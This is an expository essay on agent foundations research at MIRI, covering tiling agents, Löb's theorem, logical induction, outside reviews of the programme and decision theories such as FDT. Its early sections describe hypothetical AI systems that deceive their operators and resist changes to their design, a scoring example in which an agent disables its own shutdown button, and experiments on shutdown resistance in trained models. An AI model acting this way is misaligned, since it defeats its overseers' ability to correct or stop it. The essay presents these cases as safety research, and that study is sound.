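# Agent foundations research after MIRI stopped supporting it

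## What agent foundations is and how MIRI came to lead it

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents are, how they should reason and decide, and what it would mean for one to be aligned with human interests. An agent is anything that pursues goals by choosing actions, whether a person or a program. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, led this research from 2013. MIRI turned to policy and public communication in 2023, and stopped supporting its Agent Foundations team at the end of June 2024.

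Agent foundations research is one response to the alignment problem, the problem of getting a very capable AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers train modern systems by rewarding good results, but good results in training do not guarantee good behaviour later. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists several ways this can go wrong: the inputs change, the reward was a poor stand-in for the real goal, an adversary finds a harmful prompt, or human oversight fails. With a weak system, developers can notice the fault and fix it. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that a system smarter than its developers would be harder to fix, because nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interruptions. By default, such a system would have incentives to acquire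 resources, deceive its operators and resist changes to its design. They called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals.

Soares and Fallenstein used a case from 2002 to argue that testing a system is not enough. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had set an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The program instead turned the tracks of the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found that solution on a simulated board with only the seemingly relevant parts, so a test in simulation would not have revealed this behavior. Such behavior is even harder to anticipate when the system is more inventive than its testers.

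They concluded that developers need a formal understanding of why a system should behave well. They divided this into an exact statement of the problem the system is supposed to solve and an explanation of why this particular system solves it. The explanation has to wait until the system exists, but work on the problem statement can start at once. Their model for that work was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described the ideal solution, which is to lay out the tree of all moves and replies and then work backwards from the end. No computer can build the whole tree, but without the idea of the tree it is hard to justify confidence in any practical shortcut.

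The analogy makes the project look somewhat better defined than it is. Chess has exact rules and an exact definition of winning, and an agent in the world has neither. In much of its first technical agenda, published in December 2014, MIRI tried to define what it means for an agent to have a goal, to believe something, or to have good reason to trust another agent. The agenda covered six problems.

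- Realistic world-models: how an agent that is itself part of the world should form hypotheses about that world and locate its goals in them.
- Decision theory: what "would have happened" if a deterministic program had chosen an action that it was never going to choose.
- Logical uncertainty: how to assign probabilities to facts that more computation alone would settle, such as whether an unproved theorem is true.
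- Vingean reflection: how an agent can have grounds to trust a smarter successor whose particular actions it cannot predict.
- Corrigibility: how to build a system that lets its developers correct it or shut it down.
- Value learning: how a system could learn what its operators value, given that nobody can write this out in full.

Soares and Fallenstein chose these problems by four criteria. A problem had to allow immediate progress, bear on alignment more than on AI in general, have few people already working on it, and be unsafe to delegate to an AI system. They expected AI systems to do much of the later research, but they argued that people can't safely delegate a task until they understand it, and that it would be rash to ask a system with incentives to deceive its programmers to work out how to remove those incentives.

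### The shutdown button, in an experiment and on paper

An experimenter can test whether a trained model resists shutdown by putting it in a test environment, letting it learn that a shutdown is coming, and counting how often it interferes. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Arb Research's annual survey of the field, lists work by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind on whether apparent shutdown resistance comes from self-preservation or from ambiguous instructions.

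A theorist starts from a scoring rule. Suppose an agent maximizes its expected score and earns 10 points for finishing its task if nobody presses its shutdown button. If somebody does, the agent earns 2 points for shutting down and none for carrying on. The chance of a press is one half, and tampering with the button in any way loses it 1 point. Leaving the button alone gives the agent 6 points on average (half of 10 plus half of 2). Disabling it gives 9 (10 minus 1), so the agent disables it.

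The obvious fix is to give the agent more points for shutting down. At 20 points, leaving the button alone is worth 15 but pressing it is worth 19, so the agent switches itself off and never does the task. Between 8 and 12 points, the agent leaves the button alone, but only because it loses a point for tampering. Without that penalty, the reward for shutting down would have to be exactly 10, the same as for finishing the task, or the agent would gain by tampering in one direction or the other. Stuart Armstrong's "utility indifference" technique works along these lines, and Soares and Fallenstein called it a partial solution. One gap is that, with the reward set at 10, the agent won't repair a broken button, because it would lose 1 point and gain nothing.

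The experiment's result is about one model in one setting, while the calculation covers every agent that maximizes such a score, including agents nobody has built. But the calculation doesn't establish whether any given neural network is such an agent, and this is critics' main objection to the field.

In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) defended working without experiments. Altair, who was a MIRI researcher in 2013 and now works on agent foundations elsewhere, wrote that existing models do not display the phenomenon he wants to understand, and that the powerful agents that would display it are too dangerous to build just for a test. He cited the theory of computation as a precedent. Alan Turing wrote his 1936 paper without waiting for laboratory results, and people designed general-purpose programming languages before they had general-purpose computers to run them on.

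A commenter who describes himself as an outsider to AI safety disputes nearly all of this in a reply to the essay. He argues that humans and current AI models are at least partly agents, and that experiments on the models are inexpensive. He asks why anyone should rely on a theory of agency for the first dangerous systems if it has no implications for either humans or current models. He also suspects that computation was unusually easy to describe mathematically, and that people remember the elegant theories that proved useful and forget the far larger number that never did. Another commenter answered with a list of ideas that began as pure theory, including information theory. The critic replied that such theories gained their credibility later, when scientists checked them against observation.

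The two sides disagree about how long theory can go unchecked, not about whether it can come first. The critic's position seems stronger, since in the history of computing people also built computers, which tested the theory. But Altair's plans leave room for a check. *My research agenda in agent foundations* includes the question of how to determine whether a machine-learning system is, or contains, an agent. An answer would connect the shutdown arithmetic to real models, and safety testers could use it.

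### A narrow and a broad sense

MIRI's 2014 technical research agenda got the name "Agent Foundations" only in July 2016, when a note on *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced it as part of a new title. The new title was meant to distinguish the agenda from a second programme that MIRI was about to run in parallel. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out that second programme, a search for design principles that would keep learning systems aligned as they grew more capable. In the narrow sense, agent foundations is the 2014 agenda and its direct continuation, MIRI's later work on agents that are part of their world.

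In the broad sense, agent foundations is any theory of agency that might help with alignment. Arb Research uses the term for philosophical and mathematical work on agency, optimization, decision theory, abstractions and concepts. It lists several closely related areas separately, including natural abstractions, which is research on whether different minds form the same concepts. The boundary is loose even for people in the field. *Agent Foundations: Paradigmatizing in Math and Science*, a November 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from a discussion among interested readers that the question of what the field is "isn't well settled". The choice of definition affects any verdict on what happened after MIRI withdrew, because work that seems to continue the field under the broad definition may have little to do with the six problems of 2014.

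### MIRI before 2013

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky examined this assumption and decided it was wrong. Around 2003 the institute turned to the problem of making such an AI safe, which it called Friendly AI.

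For a long time little technical research came of this. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the institute was just Yudkowsky until 2004, and by 2006 most of its effort was going into outreach. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built two communities, one around existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future) and one around the study of clear thinking. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and published Yudkowsky's long essay series, the Sequences. Its public research on Friendly AI over those first twelve years consisted of a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three somewhat technical papers. According to the same review, Yudkowsky had done much more research but had not written it up.

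Early in 2013 the institute changed its name, activities and priorities. MIRI (2013) explained that it had already spun off its rationality training as the Center for Applied Rationality and that Singularity University had acquired the Summit. It would now put less effort into outreach, where it could not match the prestige of institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, and more into the mathematics of Friendly AI.

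MIRI chose mathematics partly for tactical reasons. Philosophical and strategic work on AI risk required readers to accept several contested assumptions, whereas a mathematician could work on a precisely stated problem without caring whether it mattered to the world. MIRI had some evidence for this. A one-week workshop with four participants in November 2012 had produced a new probabilistic logic, and when MIRI posted a draft of a recent result, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on it within hours. Small workshops were also cheap, at about $5,000 each. MIRI preferred to run several before hiring anyone, to find out which formats and people produced results.

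### Why the work gathered in one place

These problems mostly did not spread through universities, even if any mathematician could work on them, partly because Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that few others were studying. They left out program verification, for example, which they considered crucial, because it already had a lively community. Choosing neglected problems more or less guaranteed that few other employers would support work on them. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, one participant from MIRI said a reason for its turn to technical work was that MIRI had to start "since no one else will".

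MIRI held five workshops in 2013 for 35 researchers, nearly all under 30. Fifteen had doctorates, and only three held a faculty position. Senior researchers whom MIRI approached often complained that the work was not formal enough or took too much effort to understand. MIRI had found earlier academic research related to every one of its open problems, such as Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that rewrite themselves, but the workshops led to less independent research than it had hoped. MIRI also observed that people who approached the problems as ordinary mathematics could work all day on a related problem and produce nothing useful for alignment. That observation may well have been right, and it was also a reason to keep the work in-house.

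MIRI also ran much of the training. It offered workshops, visiting fellowships and later a summer fellows programme, and it published a list of recommended courses for aspiring researchers. Nate Soares studied several textbooks from that list to attend a workshop in 2013. He co-wrote the agenda a year later and went on to become MIRI's president. People who trained this way learned the subject from MIRI's staff, using MIRI's concepts, and MIRI was the one obvious place for them to apply for a job.

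MIRI's money also came from a small community of donors who already took the danger from AI seriously. Little of it came from the usual sources of support for mathematics, such as teaching posts and national research councils. MIRI took in about $1.6 million in 2015, of which $167,000 was grants and the rest was contributions from its supporters. Institutional funders became more important later, especially Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which had given MIRI over $14.7 million by July 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant-making body that supports work on existential risk, had given nearly $900,000 by then.

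At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time staff, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher among them. Much of the recent progress in decision theory had come from people MIRI did not employ, including Wei Dai, Vladimir Slepnev and Stuart Armstrong. They worked largely through LessWrong, which MIRI then ran, and a mailing list that grew out of a 2010 MIRI workshop. MIRI described itself as a hub, which seems about right for the early years. As it hired more researchers, it also became the field's main employer.

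### What "orphaned" means

An orphaned agenda is a research programme whose main employer has stopped supporting it while its central questions are still open. MIRI's withdrawal in 2024 meets the first condition. The second has to be checked problem by problem, since a question may have been answered, or researchers may have dropped it for good reasons. The word "orphaned" also suggests that nobody else has taken over the work, and the evidence for that is mixed. In December 2025, Arb Research still listed research on agents that can modify themselves without losing their goals, with an estimated one to ten full-time equivalents (FTEs), but the only researcher it named was Abram Demski, a former member of MIRI's team. For the learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt by Vanessa Kosoy and others at a mathematical theory of learning agents, it counted three FTEs and four funders, including UK AISI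 and the SFF. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, so these figures are too rough to show whether other organizations took up the 2014 problems or a few people simply kept working on them.

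## 2013 to 2016: trusting a successor and reasoning about unproved mathematics

MIRI's main mathematical results before 2017 concern two of the six problems in its 2014 agenda: Vingean reflection (trusting a successor) and logical uncertainty (reasoning about unproved mathematics). The problems are connected because the difficulty of trusting a successor arises for agents that act only on proofs, and an agent that acts without proofs needs another disciplined way to form beliefs about mathematics.

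### Trust without prediction

Vingean reflection is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who argued that people cannot foresee in detail what minds much smarter than their own would do. For example, a chess beginner cannot predict a grandmaster's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the grandmaster. But the beginner can still predict who will win, based on the general fact that the grandmaster chooses moves because they lead to a win.

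An AI system that writes its own successor is in the beginner's position. If it could list the successor's actions in advance and check each one, the successor would be of little use. The system must also decide whether to trust a successor at every rewrite, so small risks add up. If each rewrite carries a one in a thousand chance of losing the system's goal, the goal has only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites. This accumulated risk is the main reason for starting with proof, which in the ideal case leaves no chance of error.

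Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, modelled the problem using agents whose decision rules approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They refined the work with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano at MIRI's November 2012 workshop, and again at a workshop in April 2013.

In the simplest version, an agent has a goal G, such as never letting a certain power station overheat. It reasons in a formal theory T, a fixed list of axioms strong enough to do ordinary arithmetic and describe the agent's surroundings. The agent takes an action only after it finds a proof in T that the action achieves G. Suppose it considers switching on a faster successor with the same theory, goal and rule. The natural argument for doing so has three steps.

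1. The successor will act only on a proof in T that its action achieves G.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will achieve G.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code, but it cannot establish step 2, because it may rely only on what it can prove in T, and T cannot prove this about itself.

### Löb's theorem and the obstacle

Martin Löb's theorem, published in 1955, applies to any theory T that includes enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. For any sentence S, if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S. In symbols, where □S means "T proves S", if T ⊢ □S → S, then T ⊢ S.

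The statement "if T proves S, then S" looks harmless, and one might expect T to prove it for every S. By Löb's theorem, T proves it only for those sentences that T proves anyway. The argument is short if one accepts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency:

- Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S". Add the axiom "not S" to T.
- In the enlarged theory one can now prove that T does not prove S.
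- If T does not prove S, then adding "not S" to T causes no contradiction. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency.
- By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory must be inconsistent. But if "not S" contradicts T, then T proves S.

To complete step 2, the agent needs T to prove, for every action the successor might take, "if T proves that this action achieves G, then it does". T proves this statement only for actions it already proves will achieve G. An agent that could find all those proofs itself would hardly need the successor. If T did prove the statement for every action, including opening the reactor's coolant valves, it would also prove that opening the valves achieves G, and the agent's rule would permit opening them. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

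The agent already follows the rule that people often suggest first, which is to require a proof that each self-modification is safe. Some safe changes will always lack a proof, and the agent could do without a few exotic ones. But the rule also blocks the most ordinary change, a faster copy that uses the same mathematics.

The programmers could instead add an exemption under which the agent approves any successor that follows the same rule. This works as long as T is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. But the agent would have to rely on the programmers' assumption that T is sound, and its descendants could never move to a better theory. The exemption also needs a definition of a successor. Real systems delegate to scripts, subcontractors and edited copies of their own memory, and an agent that can reason about only one kind of delegate has solved little of the general problem.

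### Weaker theories and other repairs

The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic with a description of the surroundings. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves S, then S" for every sentence S. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. If the agent uses T₁ and its successor uses T₀, step 2 is an axiom, so the argument works. It still fails if the successor also uses T₁, because Löb's theorem applies to T₁ as well.

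So an agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can have at most a hundred generations of descendants, and the last, with T₀, cannot approve a successor. Each generation can also prove less than the one before it, though the system is supposed to be improving. The same limit applies even if the agent never rewrites itself, provided it counts staying switched on until tomorrow as one of its choices.

Benya Fallenstein, who later worked at MIRI, proposed a repair called parametric polymorphism, which lets every generation use the same theory. The theory gets a symbol κ for a whole number whose value no axiom specifies. In place of "if T proves S, then S", the new axiom is roughly "if T proves that something holds for κ, then it holds for κ − 1". The agent's goal becomes keeping the power station from overheating for κ steps. A successor that starts one step later will act only on a proof of safety for κ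 steps. By the new axiom, the agent concludes that the station is safe for κ − 1 steps after the handover, and its own first step brings the total to κ. The repair suits goals that can be cut off after a number of steps, such as avoiding a disaster, but it helps much less with goals such as eventually finishing a task.

Another repair replaces the ladder of a hundred theories with one that has no bottom. Each theory has an axiom that the next one down is trustworthy unless a certain search, say for a contradiction in set theory, has succeeded by step n. An agent can check by calculation that the search has not succeeded so far, so it can approve the next generation. But unlimited trust of this sort can lead to what Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose the goal is for somebody to eventually press a button. The agent can prove that its successor will act only if the button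 eventually gets pressed, so it leaves the job to the successor. The successor reasons the same way about the next generation, and nobody ever presses the button. Every agent had a proof that somebody would, so the theory has proved something false.

In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar put a form of "if it is provable, then it is true" into HOL4, a proof assistant. They needed an additional axiom about very large infinite sets. This is a more sophisticated version of the ladder, since the trust still comes from assuming more than the trusted system does. The engineering was still an achievement, because it moved the idea from a toy model into software that other people use.

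The most promising way around the obstacle was to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, although he did not show that any such agent tiles. Löb's theorem needs a proof of "if T proves S, then S", and a probability of 99.9% is not a proof. The probabilistic logic from the November 2012 workshop was an early attempt to use probabilities this way. It could describe its own probabilities as precisely as desired, though not exactly, but no computer program could calculate them, so MIRI still lacked a computable way to assign reasonable probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

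### A market in mathematical sentences

Standard probability theory does not help, because it does not allow uncertainty about logic. If the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" is true, it follows logically from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. A consequence can never be less probable than the statement that implies it, so an ideal reasoner would then have to be as sure of the sentence as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated anything. Philosophers and statisticians had known of this problem since at least 1950.

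In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues collected seventeen properties that people had asked of a good reasoner in this situation. No method can have them all. For instance, a computable method whose beliefs become consistent in the limit cannot also become certain of every universal statement as it sees all the examples. They designed for just two of the properties, that a computer can run the method and that nobody can reliably win money from it, and then proved that ten others follow. They defined the second property using a stock market.

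- **Theorems.** A slow process publishes theorems day by day. On day n it might publish everything that arithmetic can prove in n characters or fewer.
- **Prices.** Every day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 75%.
- **Traders.** A trader is a program that places an order each day, depending on the prices so far. It must work out its order for day n in a time that grows no faster than some power of n, and the amounts it trades must change smoothly with the prices.
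- **Exploitation.** On each day, value the trader's cash and shares in every assignment of true and false that the published theorems leave open. The trader exploits the market if these values never drop below some fixed floor but rise without limit.

Suppose the market price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50 on nine shares, and it could lose all of that because the statement is still unproved. From day 10 every share is worth $1, so the trader is $5 ahead on day 10 and $500 ahead on day 1,000. The trader exploits the market because it never risks more than $4.50 and its gains grow without limit.

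A trader can do this without owning shares in any provable sentence. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but cannot settle either A or B individually. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "A or B" has been proved, at least one of the two must be true, so the shares together are worth at least $10. If the prices don't change, the trader can repeat this indefinitely.

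A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it, and a reasoner whose prices satisfy the criterion is called a logical inductor. The criterion relaxes the standard in an old argument for the laws of probability, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, that a person whose beliefs break those laws will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. In the old version, a bookmaker can win by knowing one theorem that the other person does not, so only someone who knows all of logic is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues count only opponents with limited computing time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the work, describes the precise time limit as "not crucial to the definition".

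### A price for the digits of pi

The sentence "the nth digit of pi is a 7" is too easy an example, because a trader can use known methods to compute the nth digit quickly enough. Garrabrant and colleagues instead make their nth sentence about the digit at position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function. This function grows so fast that at n = 4 the position is already too long a number to write down. The sentences themselves stay short, so on day n a trader can easily read the nth sentence but has no practical way to check it.

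Suppose about one in ten of these digits is a 7, and the market price of each new sentence stays at 15 cents. A trader that sells one share of each collects $150 on a thousand sentences. About a hundred turn out to be true and cost it $1 each, which leaves a profit of about $50. If the price is 5 cents, the trader should buy instead, paying $50 for a thousand shares and getting back about $100. It has to keep its bets small and wait for old ones to be settled before it places many more, so that a run of bad luck cannot bankrupt it. If it does, its profits grow without limit at any price that stays clearly above or below 10 cents. A logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n must therefore approach 10 cents as n increases.

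The argument fails if some trader can pick out digits that are more likely than others to be a 7, since it could then make money at 10 cents too. So the theorem requires that no rule available to the traders, even one that uses the market's prices, selects a group of sentences in which the proportion of true ones differs from one in ten. Garrabrant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that this holds for the late digits of pi. The 10% for any one sentence also lasts only until the publishing process reaches that digit, when the price moves to $1 or $0.

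### What the criterion guarantees

Most of the other theorems are also proved by supposing that the prices lack some good property and then describing a trader that would get rich. For example, if the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader who bought low and sold high would make at least 20 cents on each swing, so in a logical inductor every price must converge. The limits obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that the axioms refute.

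A trivial program could do the same by pricing every sentence at zero and raising it to $1 when its proof appears. The more interesting theorem concerns sentences that are easy to write down but slow to prove. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input but takes longer to run on each successive one, and no general proof covers all inputs. Each single case can be proved by running the program. A logical inductor will come to assign a probability near 1 to the nth case by day n, even if the run would take until day n to the power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to believe Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures after checking enough of the earlier ones.

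The calibration theorem covers the sentences in such a sequence that get a price near 80 cents when their turn comes. If there are infinitely many, and if the share of them that is true settles down, it settles near 80%. The second condition is needed because the share may never settle. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where everything in a block is true or false together depending on one late digit of pi. The best price for each sentence is 50 cents, but after a long block of true sentences, most of the sentences so far are true and the 50% forecasts look badly calibrated. In this case the theorem guarantees only that the share of true sentences will keep returning to 50%.

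The theorem on self-trust bears on successors. In the long run, a logical inductor gives a sentence a probability of at least 95% on the assumption that it will later rate that sentence above 95%, even if the sentence now looks unlikely. This is close to what step 2 required, with "I will find it very probable" in place of "T proves it", and it causes no collapse. A logical inductor also learns, by induction from experience, to assign a probability near 1 to the claim that arithmetic contains no contradiction with a proof shorter than f(n) symbols, for any computable f, however fast it grows. Its probability for the unrestricted claim that arithmetic is consistent never reaches 1, so the result does not conflict with Gödel.

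Earlier attempts usually failed on self-reference. One example is the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". The sentence is true if the price is below 80 cents, so traders should buy, and false otherwise, so they should sell. If traders could react to the exact price, no price would be stable. Because their orders must change smoothly with the price, there is always a price at which they stop trading. As n grows, that price gets so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on.

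### How the algorithm works, and what it costs

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor exists by constructing one. Their algorithm lists every efficient trader by pairing each possible program with a time limit. It caps each trader's losses at various budgets and combines the capped traders into one trading firm, giving less weight to traders further down the list. Each day it searches for prices at which the firm can gain no more than a small amount (half a dollar on day 1, a quarter on day 2 and so on), whatever turns out to be true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, and the algorithm finds them by trying one list of prices after another. The firm's total gain therefore stays below $1. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm would too, so no trader can.

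The program has to simulate a growing share of all efficient programs and search by brute force for suitable prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result theoretically interesting but "ultimately impractical". In the chess analogy that Soares and Fallenstein used to justify the whole research programme, it corresponds to searching the complete tree of moves, and a usable approximation would be a separate discovery.

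The guarantees hold only in the limit, with poor bounds on how fast the prices converge, which is a more basic weakness than the running time. One of the theorems implies that the market would still satisfy the criterion if somebody set every price to zero on day 23, as long as only finitely many days were ruined this way. So the criterion implies nothing about how good the beliefs are on any particular day. Still, this one simple condition yields ten properties that people had proposed separately over several decades, which is good evidence that the definition captures something real. The first serious outside reviewers, however, doubted that it mattered much for alignment.

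### What outsiders made of the work

Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme in 2016, when MIRI was asking for money to grow. MIRI chose five results from the previous eighteen months, four on logical uncertainty and one on reflective reasoning. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, to help judge what an additional hire might contribute. The technical advisers Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a full day.

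They found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", and estimated that the five results together were about what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the exception, since its outside reviewer thought that relatively few computer scientists could have written it. The advisers generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years.

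MIRI had predicted this reception. It told Open Philanthropy that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the research had made substantial progress. Christiano's case gives this some support, since he had thought about these questions the longest and was the most optimistic of the advisers. But if reviewers would be unimpressed in both cases, a donor has no obvious way to tell whether the research has made substantial progress. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw no compelling alternative to the reviews, beyond the long conversations it was already having.

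The review is weaker evidence about the two results described here than its thoroughness suggests. The 2013 tiling paper was too old to be included. Logical induction was one of the five results, but MIRI had not yet written it up and asked for confidentiality, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, from a presentation. MIRI considered logical induction more impressive than its earlier work. The advisers' judgement on relevance has held up better. They thought the research would be least useful in a scenario close to what has happened, since deep learning produced today's most capable systems.

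Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 rather than a grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It still gave something because it was unsure of its own assessment, few other people had worked on these risks for so long, and MIRI had been early to describe the alignment problem in detail. It warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support beyond two or three years without a stronger case for the research. MIRI's announcement of the grant (2016) set out plans for growth that assumed its other donors would continue to give.

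The paper on logical induction appeared that September. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy increased its support to $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, not far below the level it had turned down. It gave more without coming to share MIRI's view of the research. When it added another $2.65 million in 2019, it wrote that it still saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

### What the two results left open

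The 2013 repairs for tiling apply to agents that act on proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had only a crude extension to agents that maximize expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They left open what test such an agent should apply before it rewrites itself. Demski and colleagues sketched basic tiling results for such agents only in 2025.

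Logical induction does not by itself solve the problem of trusting a successor. Its self-trust theorem describes how a reasoner trusts its own later beliefs in the limit of an endless sequence of questions, but the decision to switch on a successor is made once, perhaps long before the reasoner is near that limit. The successor may also run different code or see different evidence, and even with excellent beliefs it can act on the wrong goal.

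A logical inductor also makes no decisions. It doesn't choose which questions to spend time on, and it has no good way to compare actions. To choose between two actions, an agent has to estimate what would happen if it took each of them. But the agent is a program, so "the agent takes the second action" is a mathematical statement, and its probability goes to zero once the published theorems include a proof that the agent takes the first. Garrabrant and colleagues adopted the convention that anything conditional on a statement of probability zero gets probability 1. Under that convention, conditional on the agent taking the second action, its success and its failure both get probability 1.

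## 2017 to 2021: decision theory and agents that are part of their world

Much of MIRI's theoretical work between 2017 and 2021 was about why it is hard for an agent to compare actions when it is part of the world and others can copy it, predict it or reason about it.

### Two standard theories and a reliable predictor

Decision theorists mostly agree that an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility, but they disagree about which probabilities to use in calculating it. In evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent uses the probability of each outcome given that it takes the action, treating its own action as evidence. In causal decision theory (CDT), the agent considers only what the action would cause and holds everything else fixed.

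Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, separates the two. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only B or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in B if she expected the agent to take only B, and left B empty otherwise.

An EDT agent takes one box, because it calculates:

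- B alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

A CDT agent reasons that its choice can't change what is already in box B. If B is full with probability p, taking B alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. So the agent takes both. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves B empty, so CDT agents get $11,000 on average.

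EDT has a different weakness, which *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates with a blackmail letter. An honest and reliable predictor knows whether a house has termites, which would cost the owner $1,000,000. She writes to ask for $1,000 only if either the house has no termites and the owner will pay, or it has termites and the owner will refuse. An EDT agent that receives the letter pays because paying is evidence that the house has no termites, although the payment doesn't remove any. If one house in ten has termites, owners who refuse lose $100,000 on average, and owners who pay lose $100,900.

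### Choosing a policy in advance

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed what became updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai described an agent as a program that receives its memories and sensory data as input and has to choose an output. Any program that runs the agent's code, or logically equivalent code, on the same input will get the same output, so the agent should choose the output with the best consequences across all of these programs. Dai also treated the physical universe as a program that runs the agent's code.

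His main example was counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had posed on LessWrong a few months earlier. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. CDT and EDT agents both keep their $100 once the coin has come up heads. Before the toss, both would have wanted to be agents who pay, because that policy is worth $4,950 on average (half of $10,000 minus half of $100). Dai's agent pays because it never updates on the coin and so still gives the tails case half the weight.

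In Dai's first version, the agent picks the best output for the input it has received. He soon changed this so that the agent picks a whole policy. McAllister (2011) summarizes the revised version in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Before looking at its input, the agent calculates the expected utility of every possible table of inputs and outputs, then follows the best table.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gave a less outlandish example. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows every low card, she loses nothing on those, but Bob knows that any card she hides is high, so she loses $1 on each high card and an average of 50 cents a game. If she never shows a card, Bob always says one half and she loses 25 cents a game.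 An agent that decides afresh after seeing a low card will show it, so unlike a UDT agent, it cannot keep a secret.

Dai did not explain how the agent would form beliefs about what other programs will do if it gives a certain output. He left this to a placeholder he called a "mathematical intuition subroutine". He also had no method for translating preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

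### Choosing the output of a computation

In functional decision theory (FDT), an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, considering everything that depends on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrated this kind of dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. They called this relationship subjunctive dependence and treated ordinary cause and effect as a special case.

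In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The players can't communicate. A CDT agent defects because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the copy does. The copy reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. An FDT agent reasons that the same procedure produces both choices, so either both players cooperate or both defect. It prefers $1,000,000 to $1,000, so it cooperates.

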